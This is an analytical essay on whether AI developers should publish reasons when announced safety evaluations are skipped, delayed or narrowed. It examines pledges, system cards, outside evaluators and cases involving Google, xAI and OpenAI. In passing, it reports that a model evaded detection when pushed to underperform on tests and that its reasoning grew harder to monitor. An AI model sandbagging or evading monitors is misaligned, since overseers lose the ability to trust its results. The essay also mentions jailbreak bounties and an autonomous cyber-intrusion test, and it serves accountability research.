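# Whether AI developers should publish reasons when announced safety evaluations are dropped or delayed

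## How safety evaluations are planned, run and reported

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before release, and they often say beforehand which tests they will run, who will run them and when the results will appear. Some of these tests then happen late, on a smaller scale or not at all, and the company may say nothing about it. Whether it should have to publish the reason depends partly on how the testing works and on who outside the company could tell that a test had not been run.

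### What the tests look like

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

A capability test is meant to show what a model can do at its best. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, published an example in December 2026. It built Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network, and put OpenAI's models on a machine that could reach the network but had no login to it. Their only instruction was to recover the stored form of an administrator's password. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according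 to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled, which makes sense if the aim is to measure ability rather than willingness. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't prove that these models can break into any well-run company. AISI still regards it as a lower bound on what they can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that the simulation took five months to design, build and secure. A developer that promises a new test of this kind by a fixed date therefore runs a real risk of missing the date.

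A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran it through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and counted how often the model was flagged for serious misbehaviour. Astra received roughly half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported this figure itself, in its *Safety overview* (2026).

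Safeguards need a different sort of test, in which people try to get past them. Between April and June 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning a single method that defeated the model's refusals on all five questions in a set about biological risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, records the terms. A non-disclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding, and OpenAI would decide when to tell the public if someone won.

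None of these tests can show for certain how a model will behave once millions of people use it. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is hard to be sure results mean much outside the test setting. The public therefore does not always lose much when an evaluation is missed, but nobody can judge how much without knowing which test it was and why it was missed.

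### From the framework to the internal tests

In principle, a release begins with the developer's safety framework, a written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. Twelve companies published such frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI's framework includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level when, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach it, so OpenAI tightened its security around the model.

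Vague wording is the weak point at this stage. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that copied the best practice of each of its peers would have reached 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores measure only what companies wrote, not what they did. Still, when a developer writes that it "may consider" a measure, or will take it "as appropriate", no outsider can later establish that it failed to. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments from one version to the next without clearly justifying the change. Readers have to compare the versions to notice such changes.

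The developer's own teams then run their tests, trying to draw out the model's full ability. For instance, they may give it tools and extra computing time, or test a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer can drop a whole type of test at this stage. Anthropic says its general process includes uplift trials, which are controlled experiments on how much an AI model improves people's performance at a dangerous task or a stand-in for one. The Future of Life Institute noted from Anthropic's documents that the company ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for its successor, Opus 4.7. Whether a general description like this announces anything about a particular model is open to dispute. Employees know about such a gap immediately, while outsiders can find it if they think to compare the model's documents with those of the previous model.

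### Outside evaluators and their terms

Organisations outside the company, known as third-party evaluators, come in next. Among the private ones, METR, a research nonprofit, tests how far models can act autonomously and reviews developers' own risk assessments. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* is part of that programme. Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming, SecureBio for dangerous biological abilities, and Irregular for hacking skills. Two more evaluators are government bodies, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI gave all of these evaluators access to GPT-5.5 except METR, whose work for the company did not deal directly with that model.

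The developer largely sets the terms of outside evaluations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any evaluator received before a release was between two and three weeks. Evaluators could use the helpful-only version of the model, and their usage caps were higher than customers'. OpenAI offers to pay all evaluators, whatever they conclude, though it reported no financial ties with AISI, CAISI or METR. A non-disclosure agreement covers results from before the release, so evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI also has the final say on what goes into its own account of the tests. Once the model is public, evaluators can test it again and publish freely. Some government findings stay private because the government testers prefer it.

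Google DeepMind gave evaluators three to five weeks of access to Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not name them, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Within a year, it named the evaluators for Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave them at most two to three weeks.

Outside evaluators can get access to a model late, for too little time, or not at all. They can also get it after the company has started using the model internally. Outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 only after OpenAI had put it into broad internal use, whereas Meta had the outside tests of its Muse Spark model completed before such use. The evaluator is the first outsider to know when any of this happens, and may well have signed an agreement that limits what it can say. NPR describes the relationship between evaluators and developers as lopsided, with possible conflicts of interest.

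Government evaluators may also depend on companies for access to models. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on goodwill, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. By 11 October, the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing of advanced American models, according to reports relayed in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

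Outsiders have had less information about testing in the United States. The government finalised voluntary cybersecurity tests for the most advanced models in August 2026, but a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how results would be reported (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't notice that a test was skipped if they don't know what the tests are.

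### The decision and the system card

After the tests, the developer decides whether to release the model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing that informs this decision. But a company may decide before the last results are in, or fix a problem and not test again. Outsiders see less of the release decision than of any other step, and even who has authority over it can be unclear. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it remains unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' consent.

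With the model, the developer publishes a system card (or model card), which reports the tests and safeguards. The card can include unfavorable results. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model could escape detection when researchers pushed it to deliberately underperform on tests. But a developer can also run a test and leave it out of the card, or mention it in only a sentence. Announcing evaluations in advance lets readers spot such omissions. Without an announcement, they have only earlier cards and other companies' cards to compare with.

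### How complete the cards are

The most careful study of the cards themselves covers only the chemical and biological tests in three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reporting of these tests with a checklist called STREAM. For most tests, two analysts judged each item independently; all three authors then settled disagreements and sent their judgements to the companies for comment. At least one report satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria fully or in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, full details of how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, and a statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Individual tests were reported less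 fully than the combined figure suggests. For any one test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, fully or in part.

Omissions of this kind can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which looks like no progress. OpenAI had asked for a single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which made the test, had both models pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The card did not tell readers how much the format might matter. This was not concealment, because OpenAI had stated its format and SecureBio published the harder one only afterwards. Reed and colleagues chose these three reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse.

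The Future of Life Institute compared nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Only four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) described outside testing of the examined models before release. None of the nine reported an independent review of its internal evaluations. The Institute had to accept company statements without verifying them, and four developers, including xAI, did not answer its survey. In 2025, xAI had told the Institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4, but did not name the testers. Its card for Grok 4.1 does not mention any outside tests, so it is unclear whether xAI stopped commissioning them or stopped reporting them.

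Broader transparency scores point in a similar direction but are less precise. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, but the index covers far more than safety testing. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, used language models to score the documentation of 50 models and found the largest gaps in safety categories such as deception and child safety. They rated xAI among the best, at about 80%, while the Future of Life Institute's expert panel gave it a D- for risk assessment. The automated scoring deserves less weight because it rewards detailed documentation, which a company can supply without testing well.

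*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined reporting on subjects related to safety, such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources for detail on a scale from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Some of that gap must come from the study's design, because a release report that omits a subject scores zero, whereas a third-party study is included only if it evaluated something. The design less easily explains the decline over time within single companies. Meta, for instance, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models, one of whom said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation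 forces us".

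## When an evaluation counts as announced

A developer can miss an evaluation only if it has announced it, meaning it has publicly said it will run the evaluation, have others run it, or report it. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, the company and its critics agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether Google had announced anything that it then failed to do.

### What the definition covers

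The word "publicly" excludes private contracts between a developer and an evaluator, because nobody else can rely on terms they have never seen. "Will" excludes a developer's accounts of past tests. The definition includes reporting because a developer can run every test on time and still break a promise to publish the results. The statement also has to be definite enough for an outsider to check later whether the test happened, so "We may test for this" doesn't count.

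xAI (2025) used both kinds of wording in the framework it wrote to comply with California's AI law. For malicious use, the company says it uses four benchmarks, including a test of practical virology and a set of 40 hacking challenges. For loss of control, it lists only benchmarks that it "may use". One is MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. But xAI also says it will deploy a model only if the model lies on MASK less than half the time. The company can't apply that condition without running MASK, so MASK counts as announced despite the "may".

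In its framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" the results. Its *Trust & Safety* page is firmer: "We publish detailed model cards for each of our frontier models." Anyone who has read that page can fairly treat a safety report on the next frontier Grok model as announced, although the framework alone wouldn't support this.

Anthropic's statement that its general process includes uplift trials is harder to classify. It describes what the company ordinarily does and doesn't name a model. A reader could reasonably expect a trial for each major model, or at least an explanation if there wasn't one. Anthropic could reply that it never promised one for Opus 4.7. Both readings are fair, so the statement is at best a weak announcement.

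### How firmly different announcements bind

A developer loses more by going back on some announcements than on others, and it can lose more by going back on a vague announcement than on an exact one.

The first kind of announcement is a framework that the law obliges a developer to follow. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both create this obligation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article is based on the work of the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. Violating SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million. Anyone may rely on such a framework, even without having read it, because a public authority can act on their behalf. But they can rely only on what is in the legally binding document. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework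 to comply with it. This framework is much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary. An evaluation that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy is therefore a voluntary announcement. Gallagher takes the separate, thinner framework as a sign that Anthropic wanted to minimise its commitments. Whatever Anthropic's motive, a fine for breaking a framework gives any company a reason to write a vaguer one.

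A signed pledge comes next. No regulator enforces it, but the company has given its word to governments, usually alongside its competitors, and can't change the text alone. The governments, and the public on whose behalf they asked for the pledge, may rely on it. So may the other signatories, because they accepted the same burdens expecting everyone to bear them.

A voluntary framework binds less firmly because the developer can change it at any time. Customers, employees and outside evaluators may rely on the current version, but not on it staying the same. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks it would assess before a release (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). If OpenAI then released a model without a persuasion test, it was not skipping an evaluation that its framework still announced. Until a developer changes its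 framework, the existing version applies, although its conditions may be open to interpretation. Google's framework, for example, promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, and the new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and then that it had run additional ones. An increase that large seems to meet the framework's condition, so the new evaluations counted as announced.

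A dated promise outside any framework is the easiest kind to check. It still ranks lower, because a single team can make it without the board's approval or any government's knowledge, and can miss the date with few consequences. Others may rely on the date when planning, such as an evaluator that reserves staff or a customer that waits for the safety report before adopting a model.

Whether an executive's remark counts as an announcement depends largely on who made it and how specific it was. If the head of a product tells a reporter when its safety report will appear, readers can take that as the company's position, since the matter falls within that person's job. A chief executive's general assurance on stage that the company tests everything thoroughly deserves less weight.

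A long-standing practice that the company never promised to continue binds it least, and falls outside the definition of an announced evaluation. The outside evaluator may still expect some warning before the practice ends. If a developer has sent its last several models to AISI, for instance, AISI will have hired people and built tests on the assumption that it will receive the next one. Members of the public can ask why the practice stopped, but can't say that the company broke its word. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is a recent case in which there was a practice but no promise.

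### The White House and Seoul pledges

Critics of AI companies most often cite two signed pledges. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the earlier one, from July 2023, in which companies committed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations the company conducted and the results of adversarial testing, but they need to cover dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

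The words "within scope" limit the pledge more than the exception does. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of that frontier. It isn't clear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023 or moves. If it stays there, the pledge covers practically every major model since, but if it moves, the pledge covers only models that were the most powerful in the world when they came out. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model", and pointed out that OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This reason is a defence under the White House pledge only if the frontier moves.

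The pledge may also have expired. The companies intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. SB 53 is now in force, and a company could argue that it replaces the pledge. Others could answer that one state's law does not replace a commitment to the whole country, and the pledge's wording doesn't settle the question.

The later pledge is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, made at the AI summit in Seoul. TIME and *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) both date the summit to February 2024, but the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the correct date, 21 May. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

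Clause I commits signatories to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it, and their assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Clause VII commits them to be open about how they carry out the commitments, unless openness would raise the risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the details with trusted bodies such as their home government. Clause VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks. It has no exception and hardly needs one, because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

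The introduction to the Seoul text also comes closer than anything else in either pledge to promising reasons. The signatories noted that their approaches might change as the science developed, and said they would then "provide transparency on this, including their reasons, through public updates". A company that stops giving outside evaluators early access has arguably changed its approach and owes the public an explanation under this sentence. It is much less clear that a company owes one when a single safety report comes out three weeks late.

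Neither pledge gives a deadline for reporting on a model. The only date in the Seoul text is for the safety frameworks, which were due by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made both pledges by the time it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report with it. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, according to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google still had not published the report or answered Fortune's question about whether AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini.

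On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, she said that Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback and improve them, and would publish a model card at the production launch. Google had already made the model available to all of its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

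The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, together with a version that Google called a preview. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, thought Google might not have finished its tests, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until every user had the model, but he could not tell which. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a more complete safety report would come "once per model family".

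On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. It concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking, though not yet to a dangerous level. The document mentioned external testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June.

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It now named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as three of the other testers. It also told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

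### Whether an "experimental" release fell under the pledges

Google treats an experimental release as a stage of development and considers the report due with the finished product. The record partly supports this view. The Seoul signatories never defined "deploying", and neither pledge requires a company to report on the day of release. Google also did roughly what Doshi had said it would. It published the card with the preview, before the final version, which was early by its own standard.

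The opposite view is that the release counted as public because anyone could use the model free of charge. The White House pledge covers "public releases" and does not exempt trials, and Google had said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* adds that the preview, which did get a model card, was essentially the same model as the experimental version. If calling a model experimental were enough to exempt it, a developer could delay its report for as long as it kept the label.

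The case for counting the release is stronger. A small trial with a few thousand users might justify the exemption Google claimed, but this was one of the largest releases an AI company could make. The White House pledge also covered the model, even if the frontier moves, because Google itself said the model outperformed its rivals.

Google did not necessarily break every commitment its critics named. The safety report counts as announced, and most people would expect a report on a release to arrive with the release. A company that meant "within two months" could have written that. But neither text gives a date, so the delay went against a natural reading of the pledges but did not violate their exact words. Google says it ran its own tests before deployment, and no outsider has shown otherwise. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of clause I.

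The complaint under clause VIII is harder to answer. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved, did not answer a direct question about it in April, and gave names only in August, after 60 legislators had complained. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Google left the question open for almost five months after promising an explanation, so it at least delayed what it had announced, even though clause VIII has no deadline either.

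AISI's late access troubled the critics most, but it has the weakest basis in the pledges. Clause I leaves outside evaluations to the developer's judgement, and an American company's home government is the United States, not Britain. AISI had a better claim under an earlier understanding. After the Bletchley summit in 2023, a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament recorded that companies would support independent testing of "the next iteration of their models", and welcomed commitments to let the new institute test frontier models before deployment. It is doubtful whether "the next iteration" still covered a model released some sixteen months later. Companies hadn't treated the understanding as strict in any case. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to give access before release had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI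 Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. AISI therefore had good reason to doubt that it would receive the models, but the companies had still said they would provide them. The expectation that AISI would test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release rested on something between an old pledge and a habit. Google owed AISI some notice, but the parliamentarians had a stronger complaint about the missing explanation than they would have had about the missing test.

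The letter also asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to commit to a timetable for its reports, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work. These changes would have prevented much of the dispute. The reports need not be due on the day of release, since that deadline might lead a company to rush its tests. A promise to publish within a month would be just as easy to check.

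### xAI's missed deadline

The Seoul pledge also required xAI to publish a safety framework by the French summit. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that said, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." One copy of the draft is dated 10 February and another 20 February, so the update was due by 10 or 20 May. The xAI (2025) framework that replaced the draft is dated 20 August, about three months late. Gallagher puts the delay at six months because she counts from the Seoul deadline and regards the draft as largely placeholders. Both figures are right, because they measure the delay against different announcements.

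xAI did not miss an announced evaluation in May, because a framework is a document and not a test. It could also say that "we plan to" is weaker than "we will". But the delay directly affected testing. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported that xAI released the model in July without a system card. At that point the company's only framework was a draft that it expected to apply to models "not currently in development". Outsiders therefore had little basis for saying which tests xAI had committed to run on Grok 4, or that it had missed any. If developers had to explain only missed tests, a company that published its framework late would have less to explain than one that published on time. A missed framework deadline should therefore call for the same explanation as a missed test, even though it falls outside the definition.

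xAI's new framework, published in August, included the limit on lying in the MASK test. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% against a limit of 50%, according to Gallagher. The company said the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do. Outsiders could not have had this argument before August, because there was no limit to compare the score with. The limit may still be a poor one. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

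xAI has published fairly steadily since then. It rewrote the framework in December 2025 for California's law and kept the MASK limit. In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported assessments under that framework for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Another version of the framework, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June, and a card for Grok 4.6 followed in August. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless gave the company a failing grade in its 2026 index and moved it from fourth place to seventh, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index grades much more than publication, so a company can put out every document it has announced and still do badly.

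## What counts as dropping or delaying an evaluation

A developer can fail to follow through on an announced evaluation by skipping the test, running it too late, or running it on time but never publishing the result. The public can spot some of these lapses in the company's documents, but only employees and outside evaluators learn of others. OpenAI had lapses of both kinds in 2025, and it also removed some promised tests when it rewrote its safety framework that year.

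### Eight forms of missed evaluation

The table shows what an outsider could look for if the developer says nothing.

| What the developer does | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|
| Never runs the test | The system card has no result for a test that the company had named, or an evaluator says it never got the model |
| Runs the test after release | The card or an evaluator gives the dates of testing |
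| Allows less time or runs a smaller test | The card reports fewer attempts, questions or testers than the company had announced |
| Runs another test instead | The card names a different test or describes a different format |
| Runs the test but does not report it | Nothing, unless an employee or evaluator speaks up |
| Reports the test late | The card has a later date than the release |
| Labels the model so that the announcement no longer covers it | The model has no card, although similar models had one |
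| Removes the test from its policy | The old and new versions of the policy differ |

Outsiders can't tell a test that never happened from one whose result the developer withheld. The difference matters because a developer that withholds a result knows something about the model that the public doesn't, and the result may have been bad. When a report is late, outsiders also can't tell whether the developer finished testing before the release and was slow to write it up, or was still testing while customers used the model. Including the date of each test in the model card would show which happened.

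Outsiders often can't tell when a company has cut an evaluation's time or scale. If a company announces only that it will test for hacking ability, it can give its testers three days instead of three weeks and publish a card that looks the same. It can also swap one hacking test for an easier one without contradicting its announcement. Even a change of format can matter, as it did when SecureBio compared o3 with o1 on its virology test.

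A developer that removes a test from its policy has withdrawn the announcement, so it misses an evaluation only if the test was already due on a particular model when the policy changed. Similarly, a developer that uses a label to exclude a model from testing misses an evaluation only if the announcement would otherwise have covered that model.

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

In 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to customers weeks before publishing its system card. OpenAI doesn't seem to regard this as a lapse. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release" and named Deep Research among the releases for which it had already done so. If "with" can mean several weeks afterwards, readers can't use the promise to decide when a card is late. Google's promise of a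 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was similarly unclear about timing.

Because OpenAI published the Deep Research system card late, the first customers had to decide whether to rely on the tool without seeing the test results, and outside researchers had nothing to check. The delay alone doesn't show that OpenAI did the testing late. A late card is still much better than none, since others can eventually compare its results with their own.

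OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it didn't count it as a frontier model. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish evaluations of recent, powerful models.

OpenAI hadn't given readers a definition they could apply. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same week, OpenAI says the framework will cover every frontier model it plans to release, and gives o1 and o3 as examples. Its internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't offer this to the public.

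OpenAI's reason still has some merit. A model weaker than ones the company has already tested is less likely to bring a new danger. The framework likewise covers a release only if the model has a plausible chance of reaching a level of risk that existing safeguards don't address. But this is an argument for a short report. OpenAI could have used a single page to list the tests it ran on GPT-4.1 and compare the scores with those of o1. It had published findings for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, so people had reason to expect something similar for a model named GPT-4.1.

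Whether OpenAI missed an announced report depends on what it meant by "frontier", which only OpenAI could say. The label would be more convincing if OpenAI had defined it before having a model to exempt. OpenAI did at least state its reason openly, so critics could dispute it.

### From months to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the time OpenAI allowed for safety testing had fallen from months to days. The framework OpenAI published that month gives a general reason for faster testing. The company was releasing improved models more often, partly because advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, and it wanted automated tests that could keep up. It promises to run these "scalable evaluations" on every covered model before release. Occasional "deep dives", which include slower work such as laboratory studies and outside assessments,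 check whether the automated tests are measuring the right things. If a model's automated scores stay below set levels, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further testing is necessary.

Shorter testing is not necessarily a missed evaluation. Neither version of OpenAI's framework sets a minimum testing time, so OpenAI can't have broken one. A good automated test may also do in a day what used to take people weeks. But some tests take a long time however well the company organises them. A single run of AISI's Zero Energy simulation can take many hours, so a tester with only a few days couldn't try many approaches one after another. If OpenAI had announced a thorough outside test and then allowed three days for it, that would count as running it more narrowly than announced. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI had promised and how many days it allowed, but evaluators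 often can't publish the number of days without the developer's permission.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of the new text, says that OpenAI has in the past rushed tests to finish them before a release without postponing it. It describes such postponements as costly and usually unnecessary, and argues that it would be better to leave a safety margin, by assuming that a model is more capable than the tests have shown so far, and finish some of the testing after release. This seems reasonable for models well below a dangerous level, but less so for a model that may be close to one. Lateness also can't be the only thing that calls for an explanation, because companies that had to explain late tests but not rushed ones would have a reason to rush.

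### What OpenAI removed from its framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contained several promises that the company weakened or dropped in April 2025. The change log in the newer document's appendix lists what OpenAI calls "key changes", so it may leave some out.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Entry in the change log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Test versions of the model fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse | Match the tests to the access attackers would have, with fine-tuning if the weights will be public, for example | Mentions only "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities |
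| Outside checks | Independent third parties will audit the evaluations | OpenAI will work with third parties if it thinks a release warrants it and if this is feasible | None |
| Retesting | Whenever effective computing power more than doubles, among other triggers | Whenever a new or updated release could plausibly reach a new level of risk | None |
| Tests with safeguards switched on | Repeat the capability tests on the protected model | Assess each safeguard separately | Yes, with the reason that the old approach was "flawed" |
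| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Yes |

The most criticised omission concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a narrower purpose. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he welcomed the update as a whole. Goldman and Kahn summarised his complaint as being that the framework no longer requires tests of fine-tuned models. That is slightly too broad, since OpenAI still lists fine-tuning as a suitable method when it plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model can also trigger new tests. But Adler was right that the change was quiet. OpenAI did not mention in the change log or the announcement that it had narrowed these tests.

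OpenAI gives a rationale in the body of the document. It says its tests should approximate what a real attacker could get out of the model. Attackers who can reach the model only through OpenAI's service can't freely retrain it, so testing what they could do with retraining may overstate the danger. OpenAI will still test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests.

This rationale doesn't cover theft of the model's weights. In 2023, OpenAI said it would use the scores of unprotected models to decide how well to secure them. A thief could fine-tune the stolen weights, so testing a fine-tuned version is informative even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release them. OpenAI may have decided that testing the low-refusal version is enough to assess this risk, or that theft is unlikely. Outsiders could examine either reason if it were published, but the 2025 document includes neither.

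Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a team proposing a change to the document had to send the Safety Advisory Group the new wording and a summary of the evidence for and against the change. A written case for this change should therefore exist, and OpenAI could have published at least part of the summary with little extra work.

OpenAI may have stopped running some tests long before it changed the wording of its framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* claims that the company had ignored its promises to test fine-tuned versions and to have outside audits, but it gives no detailed evidence, so the claim should be treated with some caution. If the claim is correct, the new text on audits is "weaker but more honest", as the analysis puts it, and OpenAI missed evaluations from the first model it should have tested in this way. It should have explained why at the time, and a change log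 in 2025 would have been a late substitute.

Even if OpenAI had followed the old text until April 2025, replacing it then couldn't have made the fine-tuned tests of o3 optional. The company published the new version just before it released o3. In 2023 it had promised to run its evaluations before, during and after training, so those tests should have begun while the old promise was in force.

### Persuasion

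OpenAI was much more open about persuasion. In 2023, it had used persuasion in the first worked example of how the framework would operate. In that example, a newly trained model has a "high" ability to persuade, comparable to that of someone who can change opinion across a country, and OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards reduce the risk. One of the sample tests was whether a model's political articles changed readers' beliefs more than articles by people did.

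OpenAI gave its reasons for removing persuasion in a paragraph of the 2025 framework. It restricted the framework to severe harm, which it defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on rules against using its products for political manipulation, and on investigations of misuse. The five criteria include that the harm must be measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy, but OpenAI did not say which of them persuasion failed.

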